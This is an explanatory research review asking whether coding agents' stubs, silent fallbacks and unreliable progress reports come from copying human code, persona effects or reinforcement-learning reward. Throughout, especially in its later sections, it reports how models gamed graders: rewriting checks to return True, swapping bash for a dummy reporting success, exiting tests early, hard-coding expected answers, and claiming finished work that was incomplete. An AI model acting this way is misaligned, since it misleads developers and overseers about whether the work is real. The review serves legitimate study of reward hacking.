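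Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times each in both the clean and messy versions of the projects, for 660 runs. Hidden tests checked whether the new feature worked, and the pass rate didn't depend on how tidy the code was. In clean projects, the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

The tests didn't rate the quality of Claude's code, so Claude may have written messier code in messy projects. But the tests would have caught most empty functions, because a feature that does nothing will normally fail its tests. If messy projects had made Claude much more likely to leave work undone, the pass rate should have fallen.

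This is the best evidence so far against the idea that a sloppy project leads a model to play a worker who doesn't finish. But it comes from one model, and the agent had a clear description of what "done" meant, including a request to leave the project in working order. The state of the project might matter more when the request is vaguer. Untidy code also may not suggest an author who leaves things unfinished, since plenty of messy programs work.

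### A model's own earlier mistakes

In a long job, much of the context is the model's own work. If one stub makes the next more likely, as the persona calculation predicted, a single early stub could lead to many more.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a task that required no planning. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn but became less accurate as the conversation continued.

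To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, keeping the conversation length the same each time. An answer counted as correct if the model properly added the new number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

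Larger models coped better with long conversations, but like smaller models, they made more mistakes when their history already contained some. With a history free of mistakes, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue a series of bad answers with another bad answer. They also compare the effect to a drift towards "a personality that makes errors". The results fit both the copying and persona views, so this experiment can't be used to choose between them.

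Reinforcement learning trained the Qwen3 reasoning models to write out their reasoning before answering. With this reasoning turned on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every previous answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have this effect.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to give the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or earlier turns may have influenced the models less because the software removed their previous reasoning from the conversation and they worked out each new turn separately. The second reason has some support, since the models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, and removing the history also helped models that didn't reason. The experiment doesn't show how much each reason contributed.

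If the first reason is right, training by reward can reduce the kind of copying that might produce placeholders. But a running total is an unusually favourable case because the model needs only the last total and the new number, whereas a coding agent has to read the existing code to do its job. Sun and colleagues' agents copied unsafe code even though they could reason and run tests.

Mistakes can also spread through a project without any imitation. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) found that agents succeeded less often when they built on their own earlier changes than when they built on developers' code. In 68% of the 1,996 later tasks, agents building on their own changes started from code that already failed earlier tests, and the researchers conclude that these inherited failures were the main problem. *Built on Broken Assumptions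 (BOBA)* (2026), which used chains of twenty requests, similarly attributed the trouble to unnoticed mistakes, because agents did nearly as well on agents' code that had passed verification as on human code.

An early stub could do damage in the same way. If an agent leaves the cookie function empty, a login page that depends on it will fail even if the agent writes the page perfectly. Counting failed tasks would make this one stub look like a spreading habit. To find out whether one stub leads to another, researchers would have to count the new stubs and compare them with those in a project where somebody had filled in the first one.

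## Does models' unfinished work resemble that of people?

If models copy unfinished work from people, their gaps should be of the same kinds as people's, in the same sorts of places, and about as common, apart from the distortion that a low sampling temperature causes. Most should also be marked, for example with a TODO comment. The reward view instead predicts unmarked gaps in whatever the tests don't check.

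However, people also leave unfinished work unmarked. A programmer in a hurry may write `return True`, plan to come back to it, and forget. Counts of self-admitted technical debt don't measure how often this happens, because they include only what programmers admitted. So an unmarked stub in a model's code is by itself weak evidence for the reward view. A better test is to compare what share of their gaps models and people mark on the same tasks.

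Suppose, with invented numbers, that people leave eight marked gaps and two unmarked ones in every 1,000 functions, while a model leaves three marked and seven unmarked. Both leave ten gaps, but people mark 80% of theirs and the model marks 30%. A researcher who searched only for TODO comments would conclude that the model leaves fewer than half as many gaps as people.

The same measure could work for mathematical proofs. If a grader checks only the final answer, training doesn't encourage a model to point out a step it never worked through. Graders of written proofs, whether by people or models, would need to tell steps the author worked out but omitted (enthymematic gaps) from steps nobody has checked (untraversed gaps).

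### TODO comments that mention AI tools

*TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created* (Al Mujahid and Imran, 2026) counts code comments that mention AI and admit to technical debt, although its title suggests a count of the placeholders that models leave. Al Mujahid and Imran searched public Python and JavaScript code for comments crediting an AI tool with generating, suggesting or writing something. They found 6,540 different comments from November 2022 to July 2025, of which 96 contained TODO, FIXME, HACK or XXX. Removing 15 false matches left 81.

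But these are developers' comments about AI-assisted code. One example is "TODO: test this Copilot generated code". That code may be complete, and what is missing is the developer's check. Al Mujahid and Imran sorted the comments by the role that developers gave the AI tool:

| Role of the AI tool | Comments |
|---|---|
| Its output may work but needs checking | 34 |
| It caused the problem | 22 |
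| It helped with existing debt | 19 |
| Unclear | 6 |

Only 17 of the 81 comments were about incomplete code. One of them labels a function "TODO created by Gemini". The function only prints "TODO implement me" and resembles a stub written by a model.

The 81 comments are 1.2% of the 6,540, but this isn't the rate at which models leave placeholders. Calculating that rate would require dividing the number of stubs by the number of functions that models wrote. The search also misses a stub if nobody mentioned that an AI tool had written it.

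Al Mujahid and Imran compare their comments with an earlier collection of ordinary self-admitted debt. Missing or inadequate tests account for 21% of their comments, up from 2% in the earlier collection, while design problems account for 41%, down from 72%. They suggest that AI assistance may shift debt towards finishing and testing code, though they call this exploratory. Developers may also be more likely to mention an AI tool when they haven't checked its output, which would raise the share of comments about testing even if the code itself were no different.

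*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) reports that 3.95% of comments in "LLM repositories", meaning software that uses a language model, are admissions of technical debt, compared with 3.23% in projects without machine learning. People may have written all of the code in these repositories, so these figures also don't show how models' work compares with people's.

Researchers could compare models with people directly by counting the TODOs and stubs in pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that agents and people submit to the same projects. Most available comparisons measure other defects, so they test only the broader idea that models' faults resemble people's.

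### A "machine signature" of defects

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, make the strongest claim that models' faults are not just copies of human ones. They studied code smells, features of working code that suggest poor design, and concluded that AI agents have a distinct "machine signature" of defects.

Researchers asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, and two sizes of Qwen3-Coder) to solve 90 programming contest problems in Python. For comparison, they picked one human solution to each problem at random. They then used an automatic tool to detect code smells in the solutions, but discarded two kinds of smell that the tool often reported wrongly. For one of these, the tool flagged Python's ordinary `range()` function.

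Two of the remaining smells separated people from models. A "Long Method" is a function that is longer than recommended. A "Temporal Field" is a variable that belongs to a whole class but that only some of its methods use. These are the counts for people and for two of the models:

| | Long Method, short prompt | Long Method, detailed prompt | Temporal Field, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 11 | 13 | 0 |
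| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Human solutions | 1 | not applicable | 4 |

These counts are small. If each smell came from a different program, a split as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so the difference between Qwen and people is probably real. A split of 5 to 1 would occur by chance about one time in five. None of the five models produced a Temporal Field, but people produced only four, which is weak evidence that any single model differs from people.

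The length comparison also favours the human solutions, because they had all been verified as correct, while the models had no chance to debug their first attempts. Qwen3-Coder 480B and Gemini wrote especially many long functions on problems that were too hard for every model. Some of the difference in length may therefore depend on whether a program works rather than on who wrote it. Zhu and colleagues also note that variables shared across a whole program are common in competitive programming, where people want to write code quickly, so the Temporal Fields may reflect contests more than how people program in general.

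The second experiment is also evidence against a fixed signature. Zhu and colleagues used MetaGPT, a system in which several copies of a model play roles such as architect and engineer. It built five applications, each from four increasingly demanding descriptions. Temporal Fields, which no model had produced in the contests, were among the most common smells. The researchers had no human versions of these applications, so they couldn't tell which smells were unique to machines.

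They also found a correlation of 0.94 between a project's length and its number of architectural smells, and call this a law relating volume to quality. But they counted smells per project, and a longer program has more places for a smell to occur. People's longer programs probably contain more smells too.

The contest results are still some evidence against the simplest copying view, in which models have the same faults as people in the same proportions. They are poor evidence about placeholders because none of the smells is a TODO or a stub. Long functions suggest the opposite of a habit of leaving placeholders. Zhu and colleagues found that the larger models wrote extensive code for unusual cases even when they failed, while the smaller models tended to write short, inadequate programs.

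*More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) similarly reports that agents write more redundant code than people do. Redundant code does the same job as existing code in a different form. It adds unnecessary work to a project but doesn't leave any requested work undone.

### Silent fallbacks

A silent fallback is code that hides a failure by using a substitute value. For example:

```python
def shipping_cost(order):
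    try:
        return shipping_service.quote(order)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

If the shipping service is down, this function returns zero and the shop sends the order without charging for delivery. The calling code can't distinguish free delivery from a failed request.

Some fallbacks are good design. A website can show a grey square if someone's photo is missing, and the person who requested the code may have asked for this. A fallback is closer to placeholder work when an invented value replaces a result the function was supposed to obtain.

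Programmers have complained on forums that coding models constantly leave placeholder code. Some blame reinforcement learning, because a program that returns a made-up number may pass tests it would fail by crashing. These complaints are anecdotal and don't show how often people write the same code.

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, offers a similar explanation, the "Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis". He suggests that human raters penalise a crash more than a wrong answer, so training favours code that keeps running. He built a scanner to test whether AI-written code has this fault, and used it to compare 955 files attributed to AI agents with 955 human files, matched by programming language and size.

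The scanner found 0.435 high-severity problems per AI file and 0.242 per human file, a ratio of 1.8. The results of the separate checks are more informative:

| What the check looks for | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that the code catches and suppresses | 263 | 185 |
| Scattered fallbacks that weaken guarantees | 33 | 35 |
| Return values that blur failure with a missing result | 30 | 32 |
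| Poor output presented without a warning | 43 | 45 |
| Background tasks that nothing supervises | 80 | 96 |

The AI files suppressed errors about 42% more often than the human files, but did slightly better on the checks for fallbacks and ambiguous return values, which are closest to the shipping example. This is some evidence that agents hide errors more often than people do, but not that they invent substitute values more often.

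Human files failed the first check 185 times, so hiding errors is also a common human habit. Models had plenty of examples to copy, so reward isn't needed to explain where they learned the pattern. Both the reward view and the copying view have to explain why models do it more often than people.

That excess could have other causes. Parris didn't match the files by purpose. If agents more often wrote code that uses networks or databases, their files would have more errors to catch. His scanner also can't detect whether suppressing a particular error was sensible. He designed the checks after noticing the problem in AI-assisted systems, then tested the idea with his own tool.

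The results also changed between his two public comparisons. In the earlier one, with 300 files on each side, AI and human Python files had almost the same rate of high-severity problems (0.11 and 0.12 per file). In the larger one, AI Python files had 2.27 times as many problems as human ones, the biggest relative difference of the three languages. The larger comparison is probably more reliable, because the human files in the earlier one came from only 21 repositories, but such a large change is a reason for caution.

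Older models seem to have had nearly the opposite fault. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) reports that, on average, 43.1% of the code from four models was less robust than the human version. One recurring problem was that the models left out error handling, so their programs could crash when a file was missing. More training with tests could have pushed later models the other way. But this study and Parris's comparison used different code and measures, so they don't establish that models changed.

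### The same function written by a person and an agent

A fairer comparison would give people and agents the same function to write. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) came close in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They took 1,377 tasks from real software projects, emptied the relevant functions and asked agents to fill them in. The agents used the models Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. The original code served as the human version, and the agents' code had to pass the same existing tests.

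A language model then compared each agent's version with the human one and put it in one of ten categories. One was for incomplete work, such as an empty body or a `return` statement with a TODO comment, and another was for silent fallbacks. Patel and colleagues don't report separate rates for these two. A count of incomplete functions would also have been too low, because the researchers had already removed most of the agents' failures by keeping only code that passed the tests. The remaining stubs would mainly have been those the tests couldn't detect.

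The agents' versions of functions reportedly differed from the human versions in more than style in 2,153 of 2,517 cases, or 86%. But two people who wrote the same function from a description would also make different choices, so this may not be evidence against copying. Without a second human version of each function, we can't tell whether the agents differed from people more than people differ from each other.

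The researchers then asked an agent to complete a later task in each version of the project. Agents usually did worse when they built on agent code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Standard measures of the complexity and length of the first agent's code didn't explain the difference, but changes to error handling and input checks helped predict it. When an agent succeeded with only one of the two versions, the odds that it was the human version were 1.83 times as high if there was such a change (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92).

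In one example, a function in a C program moves data between servers. The human version returns zero if the move fails, so the calling code can detect the failure. For certain error messages, the agent's version prints the error and continues. A later agent left this behaviour in place, and a test for the next task failed.

However, the figure of 1.83 covers both silent fallbacks and cases where the agent added a check that made the function stricter, which is close to the opposite fault. The tests may also favour the human version, since the original developers wrote both and would naturally test for their own way of handling errors.

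Some fallbacks may have come from the instructions. Another model wrote the descriptions of the missing functions. In the sample that Patel and colleagues print, the description includes an instruction to handle a model with no outputs "gracefully" by returning a matrix of zeros. An agent that did this would be following instructions, not taking a shortcut.

### Passing tests and unreliable progress reports

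Stubs do the most harm when an agent also claims the work is complete. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes how agents rebuilt existing programs without being able to read or run the originals. They generally rebuilt the smaller ones quickly, but their reports of their progress were "often unreliable".

The clearest case was a program for building other software. It passed all the tests the agents had written for it, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. Trying to build more software with it revealed several missing and incomplete features, which took about another week to implement and debug.

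These gaps fit the tests closely, as the reward view predicts, but there is a simpler explanation. The agents wrote both the program and the tests, and an agent that overlooks a feature probably won't test it either. A person might do the same. The agent could then report that everything works because all its tests passed. That report would be false, but it wouldn't show that training had rewarded false reports. The study also gives no rate for unreliable reports and doesn't compare them with people's.

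Agents' tests can also hide missing work when they use *mocks*, which stand in for parts of a program and return preset answers. Programmers often use mocks, for example to test a shop's checkout page without charging a real card. But a test that replaces the payment code with a mock will pass even if the real payment function is empty.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) covers more than 1.2 million commits made in 2025 to 2,168 repositories. Coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks to tests, but they were also more likely to change tests at all, which may account for some of the difference. The researchers didn't determine whether the mocks were avoidable, so the result doesn't show that agents were hiding anything.

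Human reviewers may not catch what the tests miss. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, reviewers reacted less negatively to agents' pull requests than to people's, even though the agents wrote more redundant code. The researchers conclude that plausible-looking code can mask poor design choices. A convincing stub could hide unfinished work in the same way.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, a rate 32% lower than for human commits. When a person fixed a bug in a file, the previous change to that file was also less likely to be an agent's than agents' share of all commits would suggest. For Claude Code, this happened a third as often as expected. This suggests that agents don't leave much more hidden work than people do, because other programmers should then have to undo or repair agents' code more often.

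This is good evidence against the idea that agents' code has many gaps that people soon discover. It is weaker evidence about gaps that stay hidden, because nobody reverts a stub they haven't noticed. The second measure also counts only bugs that people fixed. Claude Code's commits mentioned bug fixes 1.32 times as often as human commits in the same projects, so agents may have been repairing some of their own unfinished work.

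## Does reinforcement learning create shortcuts or amplify copied ones?

People hide errors in their code, and coding agents seem to do it somewhat more often. Copying and reward together would explain both if the model learns a shortcut from human text and reinforcement learning then makes that shortcut common because it scores well. This explanation assumes, as defenders of the copying view argue, that reward can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally.

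### How a rare stub takes over

A simple rule shows what this kind of selection does. In each round of training, the share of each kind of answer changes like this:

```
new share is proportional to old share × exp(reward)
```

Here exp(reward) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power of the average reward for that kind of answer. Dividing each result by the total makes the shares add up to one again.

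The table uses invented numbers to track three kinds of answer to hard programming tasks. The weak grader nearly always passes answers that return a fixed value, but it fails many honest attempts.

| Answer | Average reward | Share at the start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full work | 0.4 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.039 |
| Visible TODO | 0 | 0.099 | 0.002 | almost 0 |
| Disguised stub | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.141 | 0.961 |

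After ten rounds of training, the total share of unfinished answers, whether marked with TODO comments or disguised, has risen from 10% to about 14%. The share with TODO comments has fallen from 9.9% to 0.2%, so a developer who searches for those comments may conclude that training has fixed the problem. After another ten rounds, nearly every answer is a disguised stub.

Because the rule multiplies shares, a kind of answer that starts at exactly zero stays there, however well it would have scored. The stub overtakes full work after about 14 rounds, and would do so after about 27 if it had started a thousand times rarer, at one answer in a million. In this simple model, then, pretraining affects how soon a shortcut that starts above zero takes over, but whether it takes over at all depends on the grader's scores. If the grader gave the stub 0.1 instead of 0.9, the stub would disappear whatever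 its starting share.

But a real training run contains a limited number of answers. If a shortcut has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each answer and the run contains 100,000 answers, there is about a 90% chance that the model never writes it, so no grader can reward it. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) therefore asks whether a solution is likely enough to appear within a realistic number of attempts. A limited number of attempts can't distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

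### Does reward add anything new?

The rule treats answers as a fixed list, but a model writes each answer piece by piece and uses the same weights for every request. Rewarding one answer therefore changes the chances of others, including some the model has never written. If `return True` scores well in one task, `return 0` may become more likely in another.

A model can also combine separate steps into a shortcut. For example, a shortcut might require finding the test file, reading the expected value and returning it. If the model takes each step 1% of the time when it has the chance, it takes all three in one answer out of a million. Honest programmers also look for tests and read them, so training on other tasks might reward the steps separately. If each step became 50% likely, the whole shortcut would appear in one answer out of eight before any grader had rewarded it.

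Researchers disagree about how often reinforcement learning goes beyond the starting model in this way. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure, called pass@k for k attempts, can reveal rare abilities, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts.

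Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the base models they started from when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning for 25 of the hardest problems it solved in another set, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of them.

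Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly made existing lines of reasoning more likely and didn't add new ones. They found that training on a stronger model's answers could add new ones. If the same holds for shortcuts, a developer could find the stubs a model will leave after reinforcement learning by sampling its base model enough times. But the team counted correct solutions, and shortcuts may be easier or harder to reach. They also limit their claim to current methods, and suggest that longer training and tasks with many turns, the kind coding agents work on, might let reinforcement learning add new reasoning.

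Some experiments do show models learning something they apparently couldn't do before. Qu describes one by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who taught models two functions, f and g, but never showed them the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and they applied this to new cases. Bansal and colleagues (2026) started reinforcement learning from copies of a model saved partway through pretraining, and the model's results improved even when it was allowed many attempts. Training on example answers before reinforcement learning, which is the usual order, narrowed the range of answers instead.

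Qu argues that both sides can be right because the result depends on the starting model. If the model's answers already include complete solutions, reward amplifies them. If the model can do every step but rarely combines them, reward may or may not teach it to do so. In Qu's tests on three small models, some that performed every step reliably still didn't improve, because no complete solution appeared during training. A modest number of examples of the steps combined was enough to start learning.

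Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, that reinforcement learning produced new combined strategies only if the model had first mastered the separate skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that rewarding single steps improved performance little or not at all on tasks that mixed two kinds of step, whereas rewarding the mixed tasks improved it. That counts against the three-step arithmetic above, since a model may also have to learn when to move from one step to the next.

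Writing a plain stub such as `return True` is a single familiar step, so reinforcement learning could make stubs common just by amplifying a copied habit. Whether it can also create new shortcuts matters more for elaborate ones, such as tampering with the program that runs the tests.

### What pretraining contributes

It is hard to trace a habit through both stages of training when the pretraining text is secret, so Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models themselves. The pretraining text included collections of mathematics problems with worked answers, each in its own recognisable format. The team then trained the models on word problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers.

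The models quickly settled on one format and dropped the others. One model began with 62% of its answers in one format and 28% in another, and ended up writing almost entirely in the rarer format. In most runs, the format that took over was the one in which the model had been most accurate, as the update rule predicts.

In the next run, the team doubled the amount of the more common format in the pretraining text, which barely changed how often the model used each format before reinforcement learning. The rarer format was still more accurate at the start, but this time reinforcement learning amplified the common one, and the model's accuracy fell. So pretraining can influence what reinforcement learning amplifies in ways that don't show up in the model's answers beforehand.

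Zhao and colleagues also found that their models picked up more of a format's minor features as training continued. One model settled on a single style of quotation marks around its descriptions, which didn't affect whether its answers were correct. Visible placeholders, such as TODO comments about side issues, could spread in the same way if they appear in the style of code that earns the most reward, even if no grader rewards the placeholders themselves. This is only an inference, because the team didn't count placeholders. Their worked answers also came from other models, not from people.

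A large rise in cheating during reinforcement learning doesn't prove that reward created the behaviour. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a model whose measured cheating rate rose from 0.0% before reinforcement learning to 49.8% afterwards. The trained model cheated 53.6% of the time even when the prompt explicitly forbade it. But the model may have cheated occasionally before training, because a measured rate of zero doesn't rule out a small true rate. If a behaviour never occurs in 1,000 answers, its true rate could still be about 0.3%, three times the stub's starting share in the example.

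The same experiments included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A strong penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within three percentage points of the untrained model. In the update rule, such a penalty has the same effect as stopping after fewer rounds, so the stub stays rare but the model also misses most of the useful learning.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a model whose cheating developed less smoothly during training on coding tasks. With no hint about cheating in the prompt, the model first tried to rewrite the tests and failed, then went back to honest attempts for a while, and later rewrote the tests successfully. The early failures suggest that the model had the idea before it was rewarded for it, as the combined account requires. But the model also had to get better at rewriting the tests, so reward did more than select a finished shortcut.

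### A few cheating examples

Post-training can also introduce shortcuts. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, fewer than 200 examples of cheating were enough to prepare several resistant models to cheat on number puzzles. The examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes rewrote the check when it couldn't solve a puzzle. The team kept the examples that passed the check. This common way of filtering training data removes failures but keeps every successful cheat.

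The examples seem to have influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which learned from the examples before reinforcement learning, almost always rewrote the check so that it returned `True`. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat from reward alone, left the check as it was and changed the target to a number it could reach. The two models differ in size, so the examples may not be the only reason, but o4-mini had demonstrated the larger model's method.

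Khalifa and colleagues then varied the share of cheating in a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, though it reached that rate sooner with a larger share. This fits the update rule well. The Qwen2.5-3B results fit it less well, because the cheating rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share but reached roughly half with the larger shares. Llama-3.1-8B's cheating rate stayed near zero even after it saw the original examples, so a copied shortcut and a weak grader together do not always lead to cheating.

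### Documents about cheating

A model may also pick up a tendency to cheat from text that contains no examples of it. In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They continued the pretraining of several models on two sets of invented documents about Claude, neither of which contained an example of cheating. One set described a Claude that often cheats for a higher score, and the other described a Claude that never does.

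In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. Some criteria for reward hacking were loose, such as whether a text used pretentious language. A stricter test looked for attempts to overwrite the function that graded a coding answer. The prompt included the grading code, with comments that described its weakness. After brief training that rewarded only the format of answers, a smaller model tried this in 0.02% of cases without the documents and in 0.09% with the documents about Claude cheating. Those rates are tiny, but the disguised stub in the update rule started at almost exactly 0.09%.

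More realistic post-training brought the overwriting back to about zero, though some milder effects remained. In a follow-up, the team first trained models on helpful example answers, after which they reasoned very little about reward. The team then used reinforcement learning on a toy task that encouraged cheating. Every model cheated more, but those trained earlier on the documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. The influence of training documents can therefore persist through later training that seems to have removed it.

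The copying view doesn't easily explain this result because the documents contained no cheating code to copy. The persona view explains it better. Marks and colleagues say similar findings arise because such documents give the model information about the Assistant's character, much as training on the Assistant's replies does. However, Hu and colleagues call their work preliminary, and they used about 90 to 150 million tokens of these documents, far more than training data would normally contain on this subject.

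### How Anthropic's model learned of the hacks

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking on coding tasks from the company's real training. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the method with open models at the UK AI Security Institute and describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The Anthropic model learned about the hacks from invented documents in one version of the study and from its prompt in the other, so it didn't have to discover them. Reinforcement learning then made the hacks common, and the model also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by cooperating with malicious people.

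This result is good evidence that reward amplifies shortcuts a model has read about, but it can't show that reward invents them. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) says that Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover hacks without documents or hints.

Golechha and colleagues trained four open models on roughly 70,000 documents describing the hacks. This taught the models about the hacks but mostly didn't make them use the hacks more often. Reinforcement learning then taught both Olmo models to cheat, but neither of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. This may be because the Olmo models started out unfinished, while the GPT-OSS models were already finished assistants. But when the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings.

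Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), at Meta and Duke University, found the same pattern in four other open models in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained the models on documents about the test environment and then by reinforcement learning, with nothing about cheating in the prompt. All four cheated, but not all in the same way. The Gemma and Llama models tended to end the test program early with a signal that means success, while the larger Qwen model tended to use a settings file that reports failed tests as passed. The Qwen models also wrote the expected test answers directly into their code. This shortcut was not one of the three the researchers were tracking, but it is the closest of these hacks to a disguised stub.

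Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120b and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, on varied coding tasks with weak graders, without the documents or the hints. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily. GPT-OSS-120b learned to replace `bash`, the program that ran its commands, with a dummy that always reported success. Golechha and colleagues had failed to get the same model to cheat from documents alone. Yudelson and Ivanov used tasks with more kinds of weakness and ordered them to encourage exploration. Whether a model "sometimes produces" a shortcut therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model.

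Even so, this doesn't prove that reward created the hacks. Both models were fully trained assistants, and programmers have long written about most of these tricks. A commenter on the article points out that recent pretraining text may include accounts of coding agents that cheat.

### A changed character or a goal outside it

Reward could spread a shortcut by changing the character the model plays. The Assistant would become someone who cuts corners, and its work on unrelated tasks should suffer as well. Alternatively, heavy reinforcement learning could give the model a goal that isn't part of any character. The model would then leave stubs wherever checking is weak, whichever character it was playing.

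Marks and colleagues discuss two extreme views of whether a language model has goals of its own. On the "operating system" view, the model only runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it. On the "shoggoth" view, the model has its own goals and the Assistant is a mask. They note that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, since programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without human examples. But a language model can probably score well more easily by reusing a character from pretraining.

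They are unsure which is right. They cite one study in which language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, and another in which small models seemed to learn chess puzzles from scratch. They expect that much more post-training would leave more room for goals outside any persona. It seems to them that the large increase in post-training in 2025 didn't make the persona model a worse guide to how assistants behave.

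Anthropic's production study supports the idea of a changed character, because the misbehaviour spread far beyond coding. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Qi, Wright and colleagues, also at Anthropic, describes Hacker-Opus, a model that became misaligned after training on tasks it could cheat on. The starting model never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, so they consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment. They warn that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate when a developer uses very large amounts of reinforcement learning.

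Yudelson and Ivanov found almost nothing of the kind. Their models cheated more on some new tasks, but scored about zero on the production study's misalignment tests. The cheating was also too inconsistent to suggest a general drive to get reward. In one maze task, a model could find the file that calculated its reward. It rarely looked, but when it did, it exploited the file. They conclude that the models had learned useful tricks for familiar situations. They also admit that their training may have been too short, and that a small penalty for long answers may have discouraged exploration.

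OpenAI researchers, quoted in the discussion under that article, also saw no misaligned persona in a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. But successful hacks were very rare in that training, so there was less cheating to change the model's character. Golechha and colleagues' results fall in between, since their models learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only in some runs.

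The documents could explain part of this disagreement. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the documents may lead a model to treat reward hacking as a single trait, possibly that of a malicious character. If so, the documents would determine what the model learns about itself when it is rewarded for cheating.

For placeholders, the mildest possibility, and perhaps the most likely, is that a model learns a set of tricks. It could learn that fixed values pass certain kinds of test and use them only in tasks that look similar, without becoming careless elsewhere.

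### An experiment with four cells

None of these experiments varied both the pretraining text and the grader while counting placeholders. Researchers could do this with small models pretrained from scratch, like those of Zhao and colleagues. One model would learn from ordinary code, and the other from the same code with its TODO comments and stubs replaced by finished functions. The researchers would then train copies of each model with a strict grader, which rejects stubs, and a lenient one, which a fixed return value can pass. They would count TODO comments and disguised stubs separately, and also check how carefully each model did unrelated work. The four views predict different results:

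| Pretraining text and grader | Copying view | Persona view | Reward view | Combined account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders kept, lenient | Many gaps, marked about as often as in the text | Many gaps, and careless work on other tasks | Many disguised stubs | Disguised stubs spread early, and TODOs fade |
| Placeholders kept, strict | About as many gaps as with the lenient grader | Fewer gaps, and more careful work on other tasks | Few gaps | Few gaps |
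| Placeholders removed, lenient | Few gaps | Some gaps, and careless work on other tasks | As many disguised stubs as with placeholders kept | Disguised stubs spread late or never |
| Placeholders removed, strict | Few gaps | Few gaps | Few gaps | Few gaps |

The persona view predicts some gaps in the third row because the text would still contain careless people, who reveal themselves in other ways.

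That row is the most informative, and the time at which stubs appear matters as much as their final number. In the update rule, removing the placeholders delays the takeover by this many rounds:

```
delay = ln(R) / d
```

R is how many times rarer the stub has become at the start, and d is how much more reward it gets than full work. With R = 1,000 and d = 0.5, the delay is about 14 rounds. If stubs spread as early as they do in the first row, the placeholders in the text made no difference. If they spread later than that but sooner than the rule predicts, the model is probably generalising from other answers or combining steps.

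The researchers couldn't remove all the text a model might copy a disguised stub from, because many finished functions correctly return `True`. But they could trace some copying directly by adding an invented comment, such as `# LATER-7`, to a few of the stubs in the ordinary text. If a trained model wrote that comment, it could only have learned it from those stubs.

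## Do remedies aimed at text work better than remedies aimed at reward?

If a model learns a shortcut from human text and reward then makes it common, developers can intervene at either stage, by changing what the model reads or what the grader rewards. But they can't infer the cause from which remedy works.

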